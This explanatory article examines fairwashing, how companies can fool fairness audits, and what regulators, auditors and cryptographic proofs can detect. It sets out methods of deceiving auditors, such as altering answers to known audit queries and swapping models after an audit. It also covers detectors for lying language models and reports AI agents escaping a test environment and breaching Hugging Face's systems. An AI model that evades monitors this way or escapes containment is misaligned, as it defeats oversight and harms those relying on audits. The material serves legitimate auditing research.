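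While the new rule stands, statistics showing that a lender refuses more women won't be enough to prove a breach of the regulation. Suppose the lender uses membership of a men's club in place of an applicant's sex, as in the earlier example, and gives "club membership" as its reason for refusing a woman. That reason is accurate, and to prove a breach she would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate. Evidence of why the lender chose that factor therefore matters more, and so does any explanation that conceals that evidence.

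A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show applicants all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). An applicant could then spot a wrong salary, but a list of data doesn't show how much each item counted toward the refusal.

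### New York City asks for outcomes instead

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits of software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, but it doesn't require employers to explain individual rejections. An independent auditor must test the software no more than a year before the employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates that it uses such a tool.

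The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. With the lender's approval rates of 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, the impact ratio for women would be 0.67. For software that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. The auditor reports results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

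A misleading SHAP report or surrogate wouldn't change these figures, because they come from the software's results. But an auditor who receives altered records will calculate the wrong ratio. Even accurate figures don't show why the groups differ or whether an individual rejection was fair. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software.

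The law also leaves employers to decide whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Because of this discretion, they couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

### What Facebook's explanations left out

Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature shows how an explanation can mislead people without containing a false statement. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues studied it in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They placed their own adverts, so they could compare the characteristics they had targeted with the explanations Facebook gave.

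Apart from basic details such as age and location, the explanations revealed at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had chosen, which tended to be the most common one. An advertiser targeting people with an unusual and sensitive interest could therefore add a characteristic that nearly everyone shared, and the explanation might mention only that. Andreou and colleagues also found that some explanations suggested criteria the advertiser hadn't specified.

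Facebook has since expanded the feature. In 2019, it began showing more of the interests and categories that had matched a user with an advert, and where that information came from. In 2023, its parent company, Meta, added summaries of how people's activity might inform the machine-learning models that choose adverts. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters that determine who sees an advert.

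These changes address the omission that Andreou and colleagues found, but the explanations are still incomplete. Meta's models select which people within the targeted audience see an advert, and a general summary can't show why they selected a particular person. Users still depend on the platform to decide which parameters are the main ones.

### Has a company been caught fairwashing?

There is no publicly documented case of a company manipulating a model's explanations to hide discrimination. The evidence that this is possible comes from experiments in which researchers built the deceptive models and surrogates themselves.

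The Dun & Bradstreet case comes closest to a real example of a false explanation. But the Court of Justice didn't decide whether the information was false, and the case wasn't about hiding bias. The Facebook study documented omissions, but it didn't show that Facebook designed them to conceal discrimination.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that fairwashing is rare, since a successful one would look like an ordinary explanation. Someone would have to compare the explanation with the model or its decisions, and the law seldom requires that before a complaint. The table lists what each set of rules could miss:

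| Rules | Who provides the explanation | Who could check it | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company responsible for the automated decision | A data protection authority or court | A plausible false account that nobody challenges |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The company using the system | A regulator or court | A false account of the model from its seller, or of how much the system influenced an employee |
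| US credit rules | The lender | A regulator or court | An invented reason, or a proxy listed without the motive for choosing it |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | The bank | The applicant, for errors in their own data | Data missing from the list, or a false impression of what mattered |
| New York City's bias-audit law | Nobody | An independent auditor, for outcomes only | A false reason given to a rejected candidate |
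| EU rules on online adverts | The platform | A regulator | A sensitive targeting criterion left out of the main parameters |

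## What an auditor can and cannot verify

Under most of the laws described above, the company that made a decision also supplies the evidence about it. An auditor can test that evidence, but most tests depend on something the company might control. The company may alter its answers to her, install a different model after she leaves, or choose the records she sees.

### A bouncer who invents his reasons

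*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses a club bouncer as an analogy for a company that explains its own decisions. The bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour. That is illegal, so he tells one man that the club doesn't admit anyone in white shoes. The man can confirm that his shoes are white, but he can't tell whether the bouncer would let in somebody else wearing the same shoes.

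A company can decide on an applicant with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as sex, and hide this by explaining a different model. The second model ignores sex but gives this applicant the same answer. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a model always exists, because it only has to match one yes-or-no decision, and half of all possible models that ignore sex do.

With a decision tree, the company doesn't need to search. Suppose a lender's tree first splits applicants by sex, then requires an income of £50,000 from women and £35,000 from men. The lender refuses a woman who earns £45,000. To explain the decision, it deletes the split by sex, keeps the branch she followed, and tells her that the minimum income is £50,000. It can write a new rule for each applicant this way.

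The woman can discover the lie if she meets a man with the same income, debts and employment history who got the loan. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair, because no single rule that ignores sex could have produced both decisions. They prove that a model has at least one incoherent pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature.

Finding an incoherent pair can take many queries. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit, then gave real applicants the employment status, sex, age and foreign-worker status of other applicants. This changed 4.25% of the decisions. Replacing only the feature that records sex and personal status changed 0.27%. They estimate that an auditor would have to test 160 pairs in the first case, or 2,555 in the second, and find none incoherent, to be 99% confident that the model didn't discriminate in this way. Treating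 the tests as independent gives lower figures, about 107 and 1,700. A company could block a customer who sent that many queries.

The test also misses proxies. If the lender uses men's club membership and the auditor accepts this feature as legitimate, a man in the club and a woman outside it don't form an incoherent pair. And the test works only if the lender treats the auditor's invented applicants like real ones.

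### Changing a few answers during the audit

Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, so a company may know which queries come from the auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers it would have to change to pass a test of the demographic parity gap:

answers changed ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

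In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a company can hide an excess of 0.01 by changing two answers, or 0.10 by changing 20. If the audit covers 360 men and 40 women, the company can hide an excess of 0.10 by changing only four answers.

Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about similar behaviour at Meta. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public advert library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

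An auditor can include some files for which she already knows the real decision, perhaps because she applied through the lender's public website. If the lender changes m of its n answers and can't recognise the k files she knows about, her chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

An auditor with 20 known files in an audit of 400 has about a 10% chance of catching a lender that changed two answers, and about an 88% chance of catching one that changed 40. Anything that forces the lender to change more answers therefore helps her.

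Godinot and colleagues' protocol hides from the company which queries the auditor will use. The company has to answer a much longer list of queries, and the auditor looks up only the answers she wants. She does this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. Because the company can't target its changes at the answers she will check, it has to falsify many more to achieve the same effect. The protocol requires no change to the model, but it can't stop the company from replacing the model after the audit.

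### A model that changes after the audit

The auditor can keep the answers and ask the same questions again later. A company that replaces its model will therefore want the new one to give the same answers to those questions. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its result would still hold after such a replacement. This requires that all the models the company could have used that fit the recorded answers have nearly the same fairness gap.

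If a model is simple enough, an auditor can work out most of its decisions from a few of them. Suppose she knows that a lender approves everyone above a certain income and refuses everyone below it, but doesn't know the cutoff. If the lender refuses an applicant on £39,000 and approves one on £40,000, she knows its decision for everyone except people with incomes between those two. A large neural network could produce the same two decisions and treat all other applicants however the lender liked.

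The more kinds of behaviour a model can represent, the harder it is to audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a platform with a large enough model can always manipulate the audit without losing much accuracy. It also proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, no method of choosing black-box queries does better than picking them at random.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company could add after an audit of limited size. Increasing the gap in favour of men means approving men whom the audited model refused and refusing women whom it approved. If there are N such people in the dataset, the auditor checks B files, and the larger group has s members, then

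possible increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s

Suppose the dataset contains 500 men and 500 women, and the audited model approves half of each, so the gap in approval rates is zero. Without an audit, the lender could approve the 250 refused men and refuse the 250 approved women, which would widen the gap to 1. N is the number of these decisions, 500. The lender can't change a decision the auditor has checked, so each check among those 500 lowers the largest possible gap by 1/500.

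| Files checked | Possible gap if the auditor chooses the best files | Average possible gap if she chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 450 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.50 |

The middle column gives the bound, which is exact for groups of equal size. It assumes that the auditor checks only refused men and approved women. Choosing at random is less effective because half of her checks go to approved men and refused women, whose decisions the lender has no reason to change.

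Choosing the best files can produce a misleading sample. A sample of refused men and approved women would suggest that the lender approves no men and all women, even if it treats the groups equally. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose sample must reflect the model's true gap. If her sample has equal numbers of men and women and must be accurate to within 0.05, a gap of about 0.53 is still possible after she checks 450 files.

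These are worst cases because the formula assumes that the company can choose any decision for each unchecked person, cares only about making the gap as large as possible, and faces no further audits. A real lender also wants to make money, and it would lose good customers if it refused every woman the auditor hadn't checked. Verma and colleagues tested this by searching for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that still matched the audited answers. The gaps grew much less than the formula allows, because these models can't set each decision independently. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the increase was very small once the auditor had checked about 50 files.

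The formula is also optimistic because it covers only people already in the dataset. Even a large first audit doesn't include next month's applicants, so repeated audits matter.

### Comparing the answers with private data

An auditor may be able to spot false answers if she knows what realistic ones look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has collected her own records with known outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. She becomes suspicious if the company's answers disagree with those outcomes more often than an unmanipulated model's would.

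The auditor has to keep her data secret. If the company knows the data and her limit on errors, it can look for answers that satisfy both the fairness test and the limit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the company can always find such answers, so a public dataset offers no protection.

Even when the data are secret, a lender can falsify some of its model's answers. Suppose honest models can be wrong about up to 200 of 1,000 people, and the lender's model is wrong about 160. The lender can add 40 errors without exceeding the limit. If there are 500 men and 500 women, those changes can hide a gap of 0.08 between them. The lender can hide a larger gap if some of the changed answers happen to be right, because those changes don't add errors.

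In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues with US employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 records prevented this in only one of four cases, where the task was to recognise whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Honest models do well on that task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on mistakes. On harder tasks, honest models make more mistakes, which are difficult to distinguish from a dishonest company's false answers.

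The methods that worked best for hiding unfairness are standard tools for making models fairer. A dishonest company applies them only to the answers it sends the auditor. But an honest lender that had equalised its approval rates might send exactly the same answers. The theory rules out false accusations by assuming that every honest model stays within the error limit. Without that assumption, an auditor would need to know what decisions real customers received.

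### Comparing the audit with what customers see

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* uses those decisions as a second source. Many platforms give auditors a special interface for queries, separate from the public one. An auditor who sees only the special interface can't tell a fair platform from one that sends her fair-looking answers, so she needs to compare those answers with data the platform isn't altering for her. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers compared TikTok's official data interface with its public one and found discrepancies.

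The two sources don't have to contain identical information. In the paper's main experiment, the audit interface recorded each person's gender, while the public one showed only their name. The auditor guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy, so in 127 comparisons she would expect about seven mismatches from wrong guesses alone. A much higher number would suggest that the platform was giving different answers through the two interfaces.

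The simulated platform predicted a high income for women 0.24 times as often as for men. To raise this impact ratio to 0.8, a common fairness benchmark, it had to change 32% of the women's unfavourable results on the audit interface. An auditor who used 127 of her 750 queries for comparisons detected this manipulation 70% of the time, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest platform. With more comparisons, she would detect it more often but have fewer queries left for measuring fairness.

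The auditor has to use independent data, such as a census, to estimate how often her guesses are wrong. If the platform persuaded her that 30% of guesses from names were wrong, she would expect 38 mismatches out of 127 and might overlook the manipulation. She also has to look like an ordinary user when she visits the public interface. If she were auditing a lender, she could ask real applicants for their decision letters, but she would need enough letters from both approved and refused applicants.

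### Testing whether a dataset is representative

Some audits use records instead of queries, and the company may choose which records to send. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* tests whether a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset could recognise a doctored sample. The simulated company doctored samples in several ways, including choosing a misleading mix of real records, altering people's details and replacing some people with others. It drew many samples and kept the fairest-looking one that passed all seven statistical tests.

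The table shows the highest impact ratio that escaped detection. The benchmark is again 0.8.

| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
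| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company could reach the benchmark on three of the seven datasets. Two were already fairly close to it. The third, bank account fraud, had so few positive outcomes that altering a handful of records changed the ratio a lot.

Larger samples made cheating harder because they differ less from the full dataset by chance, so deliberate differences are easier to detect. Combining tests also helped, because some methods kept the altered records close to the originals by one measure of distance, but a test based on another measure rejected them every time on three datasets.

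An authority that has the full dataset could also calculate the true ratio directly, so the tests are more useful for showing that the company sent a misleading sample, which may itself be an offence. If the authority can't examine everything, it could draw the sample itself, as with SHAP, but this fails if the company has falsified the full dataset.

### Proving that an explanation came from the real model

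A company can prove some facts about a secret model without revealing it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME. A lender using it first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the lender can't later claim that it came from different weights.

For each applicant, the lender then sends a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the lender calculated the explanation correctly from the committed weights, and the applicant can check the proof without seeing the weights. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the application, and a dishonest lender might choose copies that produce a convenient explanation. To prevent this, the lender and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the copies.

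The proofs took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, except with a version of LIME that starts from the nearest point on the decision boundary, which took nearly five minutes per proof. The neural networks tested were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 units each, so the results don't show that the method is practical for large models.

ExpProof would stop the lender from doing what the bouncer does, which is to invent a new model for each explanation. It would also expose the lender if it replaced its model after an audit, because the new weights wouldn't match the commitment. But both protections apply only to decisions that come with a proof.

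The system doesn't show whether the committed model was built to mislead. Slack and colleagues' scaffold makes biased decisions about real applicants but gives innocuous outputs for the artificial ones LIME generates. A lender could commit to that whole model, run LIME on it correctly and send a valid proof of having done so, even though the explanation is misleading. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it would require a proof of how the company trained the model. Someone would still have to judge whether the training procedure was fair.

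Other cryptographic methods test a model's decisions instead of its explanations. Godinot and colleagues describe a system by Franzese and colleagues that certifies a model's fairness on the data it receives in use. This deals more directly with changes after an audit, but the company has to agree to run the protocol.

### How much access an audit needs

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can compensate for not seeing inside the model. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat it as the necessary minimum and note that it works for any kind of model, lets the auditor try cases that haven't occurred yet, and exposes fewer of the company's secrets. They also say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this isn't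 true if the company gives auditors different answers from those it gives other users.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how the value of access depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the target model it had access to.

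The auditor mainly needed more queries and a larger network to estimate the demographic parity gap of small classifiers. With a reasonably large network, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's decisions.

Access mattered much more for catching false answers. The simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to make the response look plausible. An auditor who saw only the model's decisions did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50. Seeing the underlying score added 0.08 on average, and seeing the model's hidden layers added about another 0.11, which brought the average to only about 0.69.

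The third task was to recognise when a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which were sometimes told to deceive the user. The table shows the average AUC.

| What the auditor could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one of the model's hidden layers and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 30 times as many conversations but no access to hidden layers. Access to more layers added little.

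However, the detectors worked much worse on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. With full access and the most training data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, two of the models' detectors were close to guessing, and access to hidden layers made them worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned details of the original setting, such as signs of the instruction to deceive. An auditor therefore needs to test such a detector on the kind of lie she is worried about.

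### Whether white-box tools can be fooled

Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations is harder than changing one answer, but they don't rule it out. In their experiment, the false answers came with genuine activations from another input. They didn't test activations that a developer had designed to fool the auditor.

An auditor who has the weights can run the model herself and compare its answers with the ones she received, so she doesn't have to rely on activations supplied by the company. This protects her from answers altered during the audit, but not from deception built into the weights. The manipulated image classifiers described earlier would still produce misleading saliency maps, and the network with a circuit added to control its feature visualisations would still produce misleading visualisations.

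White-box access gives an auditor more ways to investigate. She can train her own feature dictionary, in case the published one contains a back door. She can also change an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the activation's label implies, or look for a part of the network that responds differently to artificial inputs. These tests can expose a false explanation, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there are none, because a large model has too many possible inputs and internal combinations to check them all.

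The auditor also has to know that the model she examines is the one the company uses. With a commitment like ExpProof's, the company could commit to the weights she inspected, then prove that later decisions came from them. So far, such proofs have been tested only on networks far smaller than a language model.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the most capable models are reluctant to give outsiders the models' weights. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

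Embedded evaluation would give outsiders more access by having them work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on this kind of evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the approach has downsides but is still appealing because access can matter so much to an audit. In October, Reuters reported a dispute over how much of the industry's independent reviews would become public.

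Embedded evaluators can investigate questions that outsiders can't answer by querying the model, such as whether the company tested the same model that it released. But the public sees only the published report. A redaction may protect a trade secret or remove an example that readers need to judge the conclusion. Readers can't tell which unless the evaluators are allowed to say what kind of evidence is missing and whether it supports their findings.

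The evaluators also depend on the company for continued access, and the agreed scope of an evaluation can leave out the most important question. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with a larger number of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. The outsiders could check part of the insiders' work by testing whether the public version of a model behaves as the insiders reported.
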